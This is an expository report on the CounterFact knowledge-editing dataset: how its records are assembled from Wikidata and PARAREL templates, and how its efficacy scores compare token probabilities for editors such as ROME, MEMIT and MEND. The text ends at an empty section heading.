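# The CounterFact dataset and its probability-comparison metrics for knowledge editing

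## What a factual edit is and why CounterFact was made

CounterFact is a dataset for testing knowledge editing, the practice of changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. It holds 21,919 records, each built around a false statement. One record, for example, places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. A researcher edits the model to give the false answer, then checks how far the change reaches and what else it altered. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the dataset and an editing method called ROME.

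Interest in editing is largely practical, because facts go out of date, models get some of them wrong from the start, and retraining a large model to correct one answer is far too expensive. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model from 2019 that may still assign "Theresa May" a higher probability than "Boris Johnson" as the name of the British prime minister. An editing method, called an editor in this literature, should reverse that order and leave the rest of the model alone.

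### Facts as predictions of the next token

Language models of the GPT type work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(next token is w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on.

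GPT reliably predicts "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", although it contains no table of facts. To study many such predictions, researchers write each fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris). They turn a subject and relation into a prompt with a template, which is a sentence frame for one relation with a gap for the subject. For example, filling the gap in "The headquarters of {} is in" with "Gazi University" gives a prompt whose correct continuation is "Ankara".

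An edit is meant to replace (s, r, o^c) with (s, r, o*), where o^c is the true object and o* is the false one that the edit inserts. For the Eiffel Tower's location, these might be Paris and Rome. The methods in this report change some of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) rather than adding a note to the prompt, so the change applies to every later use of the model.

Such an edit is narrower than an English sentence suggests, because it changes the model's answer in only one direction, from the triple's subject to its object. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

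### What a good edit must do

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) define the task formally in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. A model f with weights θ predicts y for an input x. The editor must find new weights θ′ that make the model predict a chosen alternative a for x and for rewordings of x, while keeping its predictions for all other inputs unchanged. Nobody can check every other input, so De Cao and colleagues check a finite set of them as an approximation. Much of the later argument about CounterFact concerns which inputs belong in that set.

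Three requirements come out of this, and Meng and colleagues call them efficacy, generalization and specificity. (Mitchell and colleagues say reliability, generality and locality.)

Efficacy means that the model gives the new answer when prompted with the edited statement itself. After the edit, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". This is the easiest of the three to achieve, since an editor can do it by making the model memorize one sequence of words.

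Generalization means that the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded, which CounterFact tests with paraphrase prompts. On the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it. In the paper, they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, once with ROME and once by fine-tuning the model's attention weights, which control how information passes between tokens. Both edited models completed the original prompt with Rome, so both would have passed a test of efficacy alone. But when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with altered attention weights described a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome.

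Specificity means that an edit leaves other facts unchanged. When Meng and colleagues used an editor named KE to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model also wrote that the physicist Robert Millikan's area of work was medicine. They call this bleedover. CounterFact tests for it with neighbourhood prompts, which are about different subjects that share the edited fact's relation and true object. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, a neighbour could be the Louvre, which is also in Paris.

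The last two requirements are in tension. An editor that makes "Rome" likely after almost any sentence about a landmark will do very well on paraphrases and badly on prompts about the Louvre, and one that changes the model's output only for the exact training sentence will do the opposite. Either score is therefore of little use without the other.

### The editors

Seven editors appear repeatedly in the results. Fine-tuning (FT) continues ordinary training on the new statement until the new object becomes probable. Meng and colleagues' version changes the weights of only one layer. Norm-constrained fine-tuning (FT+L, also written FT-L) does the same but keeps every weight within a small fixed distance of its original value, an idea Meng and colleagues took from Chen Zhu and others.

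Two editors, KE and MEND, use trained neural networks to change another network's weights. KE (KnowledgeEditor), by De Cao and colleagues, is a hypernetwork, which takes the requested change as input and predicts how the other network's weights should shift. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, uses small auxiliary networks to transform the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would move the weights, into a more targeted update.

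The remaining three methods are based on the view that facts are stored in the feed-forward (or MLP) layers, which process each token position separately. KN, from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), searches for the few neurons that contribute most to a correct answer and changes the weights attached to them. ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, treats one middle feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values, and adds a pair whose key represents the subject and whose value leads the model to predict the new object. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads such changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

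### Answers that were already likely

Before CounterFact, researchers often tested editors on zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a set of questions about entities with human-written rephrasings. Each test needs a question and a substitute answer for the editor to insert. De Cao and colleagues generated substitute answers with beam search, which builds answers token by token and keeps the most probable candidates. They discarded the top candidate and used the others, noting that this guarantees answers with high probability under the model. Mitchell and colleagues took theirs from the top-ranked predictions of a question-answering model trained on zsRE.

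An edit is easier when the model already gives the new answer a high probability. Suppose the model's top two answers have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30. An edit that moves 0.03 from the first to the second changes them to 0.32 and 0.33, which reverses their order and counts as a success. If the new answer starts at 0.001 instead, the same shift raises it only to 0.031, still below 0.32, and the edit fails.

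In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of target affected their own learned editor on zsRE. Edits succeeded in 97.41% of cases when the target was another candidate from the beam search, and in 94.46% when it was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The failure rate on the edited question therefore more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. On paraphrases, the success rates were 97.03% and 94.45%. Hase and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well editors repair models. These results come from one editor on a small model, so the size of the gap may differ for other editors and models.

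Their remedy was to test editors on real mistakes, with the truth as the target. Meng and colleagues cite the complaint but chose to use deliberately false statements instead. Their own run on zsRE, where the targets are true facts, helps explain why. In one record, the target is 1958, the year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned. True facts may appear many times in a model's training data. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 22.2% on efficacy in that run before any editing. Part of any editor's score on true facts may therefore reflect what the model could already do.

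Using a false fact mostly rules out this explanation. Training text gives a model little reason to put Gazi University in Glasgow, so "Glasgow" starts out less probable than "Ankara". If "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" after the edit, the edit is the likely cause. If the model also answers "Glasgow" when the question is reworded, it is unlikely to have learned that answer from its training data.

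The new object usually starts out less probable than the true one, but not always. Unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the new object a higher probability in 22.2% of the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues tested (the match with the zsRE figure is a coincidence, since the two scores follow different rules). For those records, a preference for the falsehood after the edit doesn't show that the editor worked. The rule for success is also more lenient than on zsRE, where an edit counted only if the desired answer was the most probable one. On CounterFact, the new object need only be more probable than the true object. Meng and colleagues therefore changed both the difficulty of the facts and the rule for success at the same time, and it is not obvious in advance which change matters more.

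Another objection is to using false facts at all. Hase and colleagues argued for testing corrections because people want an editor to fix a model's errors, not introduce new ones. Overwriting an answer the model gets right may well be a different task from supplying one it lacks. But Meng and colleagues were studying how a model stores facts, and for that a clean signal matters more than a realistic request. They state that ROME is not meant as a practical tool for large-scale training. They also kept zsRE as a second test, which covers the insertion of true facts to some extent.

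### Damage that random questions miss

The other weakness of zsRE was its measure of specificity. Mitchell and colleagues had added to each record one question unrelated to the edit, drawn at random from the dataset. Specificity is the edited model's accuracy on these questions. For example, the record about the Panzer 58 comes with a question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 10,000 records and obtained the following percentages. "Trained on zsRE" marks versions of KE and MEND that they had trained on the same kind of data.

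| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| FT | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| FT+L | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| KE | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 |
| KE, trained on zsRE | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

The editors' scores differ widely in the first two columns. In the third, every editor scores between 23.2 and 24.9, compared with 24.2 for the unedited model, and each figure has a margin of ±0.5. KE scores slightly higher than the unedited model.

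The flat column doesn't show that these editors are harmless. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after fine-tuning, a drop of nearly 38 points. The same editor lowered the score on zsRE by only one point. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the inserted facts and the scoring rule differ as well as the questions, but the drop on CounterFact is so large that fine-tuning is unlikely to be harmless.

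Meng and colleagues blame the random sampling. Bleedover is most likely among related subjects, and a question drawn at random from the enormous space of possible facts will seldom be about one of them. The low starting accuracy probably hides some bleedover too, because GPT-2 XL got only about a quarter of the unrelated questions right before editing, and accuracy does not change when an edit swaps one wrong answer for another. Hase and colleagues found that such swaps are common. In their zsRE experiments, about 96% of correct predictions stayed the same after an edit, but only about 75% of incorrect ones did.

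The zsRE specificity measure, which uses random questions, can detect severe damage to a model. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and applying ROME once for each fact reduced specificity from 27.0% to 0.9%. However, the measure does not detect the local harm that a single edit may do.

Hase and colleagues had already found that nearby facts are harder to protect from an edit than random ones. On data from Wikidata5m, a large collection of fact triples, their editor left 63.51% of predictions unchanged on random inputs, but only 47.85% on inputs about the same person as the edit but a different relation, such as where a prize-winner had studied. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts instead keep the relation and the true object and change the subject, because Meng and colleagues expected a model to represent such subjects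 similarly, so that an edit to one would affect the others. These prompts don't test the side effects that Hase and colleagues measured, which were on other facts about the edited subject.

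## How a CounterFact record is built from Wikidata

People wrote the sentence frames in CounterFact, and a program assembled nearly everything else. The facts are triples from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The frames come mostly from PARAREL, an earlier collection of paraphrases. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the ROME paper, describes the procedure, and the later version changed only details. The same few rules produced all 21,919 records, so an oddity in one rule can affect thousands of tests.

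### Templates from PARAREL

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built PARAREL in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to test whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. For example, a model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC should also complete "Seinfeld premiered on" with NBC. PARAREL has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation and an average of 8.63.

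Elazar and colleagues started from LAMA, an older test of factual knowledge with one template per relation. They added paraphrases from LPAQA, an automatically generated collection, after removing the incorrect ones. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and extracted more templates from those by hand. The annotators also wrote some templates themselves. Two more experts corrected the whole set and discarded any template they could not agree on.

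To check the templates, graduate students judged whether pairs of filled-in templates were paraphrases. Their answers matched the intended label for 95.5% of the 156 paraphrase pairs and 98.3% of the 61 control pairs, which combined templates from different relations. These figures are slightly inflated because Elazar and colleagues asked the students to recheck any answer that did not match. Still, a person would nearly always judge that two PARAREL templates for the same relation mean the same thing.

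Language models often give different answers when a prompt is paraphrased. BERT-large, a model that fills in blanks, gave the same answer to two paraphrases in 61.1% of cases on average, even though it could choose only among objects that occur with the relation. A model's answers therefore already vary with the wording before it is edited, which makes the paraphrase score harder to interpret.

PARAREL probably also explains why CounterFact's answers are so short. To compare several models fairly, Elazar and colleagues kept only the facts whose object was a single token in every model, which left 26,813 facts. The objects in CounterFact are mostly names or words such as "Ankara", "French" and "linebacker". They may still be more than one token in GPT-2 or GPT-J, because each family of models tokenizes text differently.

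### The sampling rules

Each record starts from one PARAREL entry, which supplies a true triple (s, r, o^c) and the templates for the relation r. Let P(s, r) be the set of prompts that result from putting the subject s into each of those templates. The program then builds the record as follows:

1. It draws one prompt p* from P(s, r). The editor sees this prompt and no other.
2. It draws the new object o* from the PARAREL triples that have the same relation, using a weighted sample.
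3. It draws two paraphrase prompts from the rest of P(s, r), leaving out p*.
4. It queries Wikidata for other subjects s′ that have the same relation and the same true object, forms the prompts P(s′, r) for all of them, and samples ten as neighbourhood prompts.
5. It samples ten generation prompts from a small set that Meng and colleagues wrote by hand for the relation.
6. It collects reference texts, which are Wikipedia articles about subjects that really do have the new object.

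The second rule makes the false answer the same kind of thing as the true one, so a city replaces a city and a language replaces a language. The false answer may still not fit the subject. For example, record 15 changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football player, from linebacker to goaltender, a position in other sports.

Meng and colleagues do not give the weights for this draw, but they sample from triples rather than from a list of distinct objects, which suggests that common objects come up more often. If London were the object in 100 of a relation's 600 triples, it would have a one in six chance of becoming the new object, while an object that occurred once would have a one in 600 chance. A model is also likely to assign higher probabilities to common objects. This may partly explain why unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the new object a higher probability than the true one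 in 22.2% of records.

CounterFact's records are not filtered by whether a model can complete the original fact correctly. The dataset is the same for every model, so some edits must target facts that the model already got wrong. For their experiments on where GPT-2 XL stores facts, Meng and colleagues needed facts that the model could complete correctly, so they made a separate list of 1,000. They had the model continue prompts built from CounterFact's facts and templates, always taking the most probable token, and kept a prompt only if the correct object appeared before any other capitalized word.

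In the first version of the paper, each record also included "essence texts", which were Wikipedia articles about the edited subject. If an edit changes the developer of *Mario Kart* from Nintendo to Microsoft, the model should still describe *Mario Kart* as a video game, not office software, so an article about the game should not become much less probable. Meng and colleagues called this test a simple heuristic. The later version of the paper drops it and so has no direct test of other facts about the edited subject.

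### Record 1067, field by field

The ROME paper prints one record in full, the one that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| case_id | 1067 |
| pararel_idx | 21136 |
| prompt | "The headquarters of {} is in" |
| entity | Gazi University |
| relation_id | P159 |
| target_new | Glasgow (Q4093) |
| target_true | Ankara (Q3640) |
| paraphrase_prompts | "Gazi University is headquartered in"; "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" |
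| neighborhood_prompts | ten prompts about nine organizations with headquarters in Ankara |
| generation_prompts | ten prompts, of which three are distinct |

The number after pararel_idx identifies the PARAREL entry that the record came from. Codes beginning with P and Q are Wikidata's identifiers for relations and entities, and P159 means "headquarters location". The identifiers specify which Glasgow the record is about, but the model is given only the word, which is usually enough. In another record, the edit is that a man named Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". Wikidata shows that this is a kind of music, but the prompts don't make that clear. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL generated text about pastoral landscapes and GPT-J about grazing livestock.

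The nine neighbours are two television channels, two football clubs, a bank, an airline, an intelligence agency, a historical society and the Turkish Red Crescent. None is a university. The Wikidata query requires only that the headquarters be in Ankara, so a neighbour need not resemble the edited subject in any other way.

One of the nine, Agricultural Bank, appears twice with different wording, because the program samples prompts rather than subjects. Two of the ten neighbourhood prompts use the same template as the edit. For example, "The headquarters of National Intelligence Organization is in" differs from the edited prompt only in the subject's name. Five more use the template of one of the paraphrases.

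The generation prompts bring up the location indirectly, so a model has to use the new location to continue them sensibly. One is "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including", and another is about how to get there. Meng and colleagues repeated prompts deliberately because the model picks its words partly at random, and they wanted to give each prompt more than one chance to produce a relevant continuation. The reference texts are in a separate 883-megabyte file. For this record, they would be Wikipedia articles about organizations whose headquarters really are in Glasgow.

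### What the composition table counts

Meng and colleagues summarize the dataset as follows.

| Item | Total | Per relation | Per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 21,919 | 645 | 1 |
| Subjects | 20,391 | 624 | 1 |
| Objects | 749 | 60 | 1 |
| Counterfactual statements | 21,595 | 635 | 1 |
| Paraphrase prompts | 42,876 | 1,262 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood prompts | 82,650 | 2,441 | 10 |
| Generation prompts | 62,346 | 1,841 | 3 |

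The table leaves out the number of relations, but dividing the 21,919 records by the average of 645 per relation gives 34, four fewer than in PARAREL. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found 27 relations with at least 300 records each. The other seven can hold at most 7 × 299 = 2,093 records, less than a tenth of the dataset. The relations include a person's citizenship, native language and place of work, a country's official language, and a product's owner. The mix of relations affects an average score because some are harder to edit than others. For example, every editor tested in the MEMIT paper had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays.

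The table's totals must count each distinct prompt once, however many records contain it. Ten neighbourhood prompts for each of 21,919 records would make 219,190, but the table lists 82,650. The table also lists three generation prompts per record, whereas record 1067 holds ten, only three of them distinct.

The column of per-relation averages supports this reading. If no two relations shared an object, 34 relations with an average of 60 objects each would have 2,040 objects, but the total is 749. A country such as France can be the answer for several relations, and the total counts it only once.

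Each distinct neighbourhood prompt appears 219,190 / 82,650 = 2.65 times on average. Prompts recur because the pool of neighbours depends on the relation and the true object, not on the edited subject. For example, every record that changes a headquarters location from Ankara to somewhere else uses the same pool of Ankara organizations. Paraphrase prompts rarely recur because they contain the edited subject's name, and 42,876 of a possible 43,838 are distinct.

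Records reuse subjects in their neighbourhood prompts, so the neighbourhood test is effectively smaller than its number of prompts suggests. If a model can't correctly predict where the channel TRT Haber is based, its score can be lower in every record with a prompt about TRT Haber. Results from such records are therefore not fully independent. Meng and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals around averages over records, and these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow if they treat the records as independent.

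The figures also indicate that the program sampled each record's generation prompts with replacement. If each relation has three prompts and the program draws ten times, the chance that a given prompt never comes up is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. The expected number of distinct prompts per record is then 3 × (1 − 0.017) = 2.95, which matches the table's 1,841 generation prompts per relation divided by its 624 subjects. About one record in twenty would lack one of the three prompts by chance, and record 15, with only two distinct prompts, looks like one of these.

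The row for subjects shows an average of 624 distinct subjects in each of 34 relations. That makes about 21,200 combinations of subject and relation, roughly 700 fewer than the number of records, so some records must have the same subject and relation as another record. These repeats may come from relations that allow several correct answers, of which PARAREL has seven.

### The released files

Meng and colleagues distribute the records in counterfact.json, a 43-megabyte file dated May 2022. Records with the same subject and relation cause no problem as long as a researcher edits the original model afresh for each one, but they do when MEMIT inserts many of them together. For example, no editing method can satisfy both a record that has Michael Jordan playing baseball and another that has him playing soccer.

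For the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues therefore removed facts that would set the same subject and relation to different objects. The filtered data is in a second file, the 41-megabyte multi_counterfact.json, from November 2022. It has 20,877 records according to *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), so the filter removed 1,042, or 4.8%. Keeping one record from each conflicting group would have removed about 700 at most, so the filter seems to have dropped some groups entirely.

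The paraphrase prompts also differ, though less obviously. In record 1067, as the ROME paper prints it, they are plain templates with the subject filled in, as the sampling rules require. The MEMIT paper prints record 15, in which an unrelated sentence or fragment precedes each paraphrase. One prompt reads "Victoriano Salado Alvarez (1867-1931). Which position does Percy Snow play? They play as". The other begins with a remark about something "found in the Indomalayan realm" before mentioning Percy Snow.

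This occurs in more than one record. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their own editor on the filtered data, which they call Multi-CounterFact, and described its paraphrases as rewordings with unrelated text in front. The sampling rules in the ROME paper do not mention this text. The MEMIT paper labels record 15 as a sample of CounterFact, so the unfiltered file probably contains the additions too.

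The composition table hints at when the random opening sentences were added. If nearly every paraphrase began with one, hardly any two would be identical, yet the table implies 962 repeats. The table was already in the first version of the paper, so the count may well predate the extra text. A paraphrase score on such prompts depends on both whether the edit carries over to new wording and whether it survives a distraction, and the score alone cannot separate the two. Anyone reproducing a result should check the actual prompts in the file and not rely on the printed example.

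### Simplified copies, splits and extensions

Other researchers have cut the records down for their own purposes. *counterfact-tracing* is a copy for studying how models recall facts. It keeps all 21,919 edit prompts with their true and false answers and drops every paraphrase, neighbourhood and generation prompt. Its description recommends measuring the difference between the scores z of the two answers, at least when each is a single token. This is the same as comparing the logarithms of their probabilities, because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

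log P(Ankara) − log P(Glasgow) = z_Ankara − z_Glasgow

The reason given for taking the difference between two cities' scores is that part of a model's computation determines only what type of answer should come next, such as a city. That part raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the user azhx published *counterfact-simple*, which turns the records into single statements labeled "true" or "false". It has 118,363 training statements and 13,151 test statements, for a total of 131,514, or exactly six per record. This is consistent with one edit prompt and two paraphrases per record, each completed once with the true object and once with the false one. Neither the training count nor the test count is divisible by six, so at least one record has statements in both sets. If azhx split the statements at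 random, very many records do. A classifier could then be trained on a fact and tested on a rewording of it.

Editors that need training also require a split. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 records for training, 1,919 for validation and 10,000 for the edits. Each record in its version has one paraphrase and one neighbourhood prompt, compared with two and ten in the original. Its example paraphrase, "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of", has no unrelated sentence in front and reads more like one of CounterFact's indirect generation prompts than like a PARAREL template. Results on this version and on the original files therefore come from different tests, even where the dataset name is the same.

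Reusing neighbours also complicates any such split, because two records about different subjects can share a neighbourhood prompt, with one record in the training set and the other in the test set. An editor that learns during training to leave predictions about the Ankara organizations unchanged might then score well on them in testing without having learned anything more general. To prevent this, a split would have to keep all records with the same relation and true object in the same set. Methods such as ROME, which need no training set of edits, don't have this problem.

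Many evaluations use only part of the data. Meng and colleagues tested editors on 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL and on 2,000 with GPT-J. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model with a different architecture, uses the first 2,000 records. Two CounterFact scores may therefore be based on different records, numbers of prompts and kinds of paraphrase.

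Some later datasets add tests to CounterFact records. CounterFactPlus, as *STEAM* (2025) describes it, takes 1,031 records and gives each a question that requires a second step of reasoning. One of its edits makes Skype a product of Apple instead of Microsoft. The added question is who founded the company that created Skype, and the expected answer after the edit is Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. CounterFactPlus is not the same dataset as CounterFact+, a 2023 variant that puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt.

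## The efficacy score as a comparison of two probabilities

To measure efficacy, Meng and colleagues give the edit prompt to the edited model and look up the probabilities of two answers, the new object o* and the true object o^c. The Efficacy Score (ES) is the share of records in which the new object is the more probable of the two:

ES = share of records with P(o*) > P(o^c)

The Efficacy Magnitude (EM) is the average gap between the same two probabilities:

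EM = mean of P(o*) − P(o^c)

Meng and colleagues report ES and EM as percentages. ES ranges from 0 to 100 and EM from −100 to 100. A negative EM means that the true object has a higher average probability than the counterfactual one.

Suppose two editors each try to change a model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. After edit A, the model assigns "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01. After edit B, it assigns "Rome" 0.04, "Paris" 0.03 and some other word 0.50. Both edits pass because "Rome" is more probable than "Paris", so ES for the pair is 100%. The gaps are 0.89 and 0.01, which average 0.45, so EM is 45.

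A program that always takes the most probable token would write "Rome" after edit A and the other word after edit B. If it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would produce "Rome" about once in 25 attempts after edit B. How bad this is depends on the other word, which neither ES nor EM takes into account. If the word is "the", the continuation may be "the Italian capital", but if it is "Lyon", the edit has failed in any ordinary sense.

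The model's original answer can remain more probable than both of the words being compared. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues first describe the test informally as a comparison with the model's original prediction, but their formal definition uses the true object from Wikidata. The prediction and the true object differ whenever the model did not know the fact, and CounterFact does not filter out such cases. For example, a model might wrongly place Gazi University in Istanbul with a probability of 0.40 and give the correct answer, Ankara, 0.05. An edit meant to change the answer to Glasgow passes if it raises Glasgow from 0.001 to 0.06, above Ankara's 0.05, even if Istanbul stays at 0.40 and the model still answers "Istanbul". Meng and colleagues say that the comparison defines a successful edit only "at a superficial level", and they add other measures for that reason.

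### Answers of several tokens

The formulas treat the probability of an answer as a single number, but a name such as "Glasgow" may be several tokens long, and there is more than one way to combine the token probabilities. Neither the ROME paper nor the MEMIT paper specifies which method it uses, but the notation in both suggests the product, which is the probability of the whole sequence.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, a paper about protecting a model's other abilities during editing, write out a formula for what they call the ROME/MEMIT convention. For an answer of T tokens, it takes the average negative log-likelihood per token:

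NLL(o) = −(1/T) × [log P(o_1) + log P(o_2) + … + log P(o_T)]

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens. An edit passes if NLL(o*) is lower than NLL(o^c). The NLL is sometimes called the average cross-entropy, which is equivalent when each position has one correct token.

The verbal descriptions are less exact than the formula. Kwon and colleagues call the comparison "sequence-level" and also say that it concerns the average token probability, but the formula gives neither the product nor the ordinary average. Reversing the logarithm shows what it does give:

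exp(−NLL) = (P(o_1) × P(o_2) × … × P(o_T))^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The choice can decide whether an edit passes, for example when the new object has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the true object is a single token with a probability of 0.20.

| How the tokens are combined | New object | True object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.20 | Fail |
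| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.20 | Pass |

The published scores come from evaluation scripts in *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the code repository that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) released for the method. Kwon and colleagues refer to a variable in ROME's code by name, which suggests that they worked from the code as well as the papers. Their account is flawed on the neighbourhood score, which they describe as an argmax test although both papers define it as a two-way comparison. The papers don't contradict their account of efficacy, though, and the published figures very probably use the geometric mean.

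ES resembles a multiple-choice question with two options. As EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains, scoring such questions by the plain product of token probabilities tends to favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1. This is a good reason to adjust for length, but EleutherAI, the research group that trained GPT-J, uses the unadjusted product for the accuracy figure that its evaluation software reports as "acc".

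The adjustment introduces its own bias, because the later tokens of a name are often almost certain once the first has appeared. Suppose the new object, "Glasgow", is split into "Glas" and "gow", and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.04 and the second nearly 1. The probability that the model writes "Glasgow" is about 0.04, but the geometric mean is 0.20. If the true object, "Ankara", is one token with a probability of 0.15, the edit passes, although the model would write "Ankara" almost four times as often. With two near-certain tokens after the first, the geometric mean would rise to 0.34. An edit therefore looks better when its new object is long and worse when its true object is long.

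None of this affects ES when the two answers have the same number of tokens, because taking the same root of two products doesn't change which is larger, though it does change EM. The preference for single-token objects in PARAREL limits the problem, but how much depends on the tokenizer. Some studies avoid the problem by testing only single-token targets.

The word "efficacy" can also refer to a different measure. In EasyEdit, a widely used software library for knowledge editing, it is the fraction of the new object's tokens that the model ranks first, according to Kwon and colleagues. A two-token answer with one correct token scores 0.5. An efficacy of 83% from EasyEdit is therefore not comparable to an ES of 83%.

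### Efficacy in the published results

The same editors score quite differently on the two measures. Meng and colleagues obtained the following figures with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, they did not report results for KN, KE, or the versions of KE and MEND they had trained on CounterFact.

| Editor | ES, GPT-2 XL | EM, GPT-2 XL | ES, GPT-J | EM, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 22.2 | −4.8 | 16.3 | −7.2 |
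| KN | 28.7 | −3.4 | – | – |
| KE | 84.3 | 33.9 | – | – |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 97.0 | – | – |
| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 97.4 | 71.5 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 99.2 | – | – |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 91.5 | 99.6 | 95.0 |
| FT | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Before any edit, the probability GPT-2 XL gives the true object is on average only 4.8 percentage points higher than the one it gives the false object. This average may combine a few facts for which the true object is probable with many for which both objects are improbable. Some prompts do little to elicit the answer. For example, the edit prompt in record 15 is "Percy Snow, the", which could continue in many ways without naming a playing position. When both probabilities start near zero, an edit can reverse their order by changing them very little.

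Low scores also need to be compared with the unedited model's score. KN scores 28.7%, only 6.5 points above the unedited model's 22.2%. If KN did not undo any of the passes the model started with, it reversed the order of the two probabilities in about 8% of the records the unedited model failed (6.5 of 77.8 percentage points).

ES doesn't distinguish between editors near the top of its scale. Six of the eight rows for edited GPT-2 XL lie between 99.1 and 100.0. MEND and FT+L both have an ES of 99.1, but their EMs are 70.9 and 91.5, each with an error margin of less than one point. Both editors nearly always make the new object more probable than the true one, but the average gap is much larger for FT+L.

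EM also gives a minimum for how often the new object must have been the model's first choice, at least for single-token answers. A token with a probability above 0.5 is bound to be the most probable one, and a gap above 0.5 implies such a probability. No gap can exceed 1. If a share q of the gaps were 0.5 or less, the average could therefore be at most 0.5q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.5q. Solving for q gives:

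share of edits with the new object ranked first ≥ 2 × EM − 1

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, with EM written as 0.979, the minimum is 95.8%. It is 83.0% for FT+L and 41.8% for MEND. For KE the formula gives a negative number, which is no use as a minimum. The true shares may be far higher than these minimums. The argument also doesn't strictly cover answers of several tokens, because their geometric mean can be above 0.5 even when the first token is not the most probable one. Even so, cases like edit B can account for only a small part of ROME's near-perfect ES on single edits, though they could be common among KE's passes.

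Like ES, EM eventually reaches a ceiling. FT, ROME and the CounterFact-trained MEND all have an ES of 100.0 on GPT-2 XL, and their EMs are within 1.3 points of each other. A higher EM at this level is little reason to prefer one of them, because it only shows that the model assigns a higher probability to the inserted answer on the one prompt the editor was given.

An ES near 50% also needs careful interpretation. Chance alone should produce about this score, because the true and new objects come from the same relation and, roughly, the same pool of common answers. A model so damaged that it no longer responded to the subject would still prefer the new object in about half of the records.

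The MEMIT paper reports a similar case, in which Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. ES was 50.2%, compared with 15.2% for the unedited model, and the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were 50.4% and 50.2%. All three scores are at the chance level, and the edited model's free text bore almost no resemblance to the reference articles. The higher ES is therefore more likely to be the result of a ruined model than of successful edits to about a third of the facts.

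A high ES does not rule out such damage either. In the same experiment, fine-tuning with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reached 99.4%, slightly more than MEMIT's 98.9%, but Meng and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's text generation as a complete failure. The MEMIT paper does not report EM, which might not have exposed the problem, since fine-tuning's EM was also close to 100 in the earlier experiments.

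### The rewrite score

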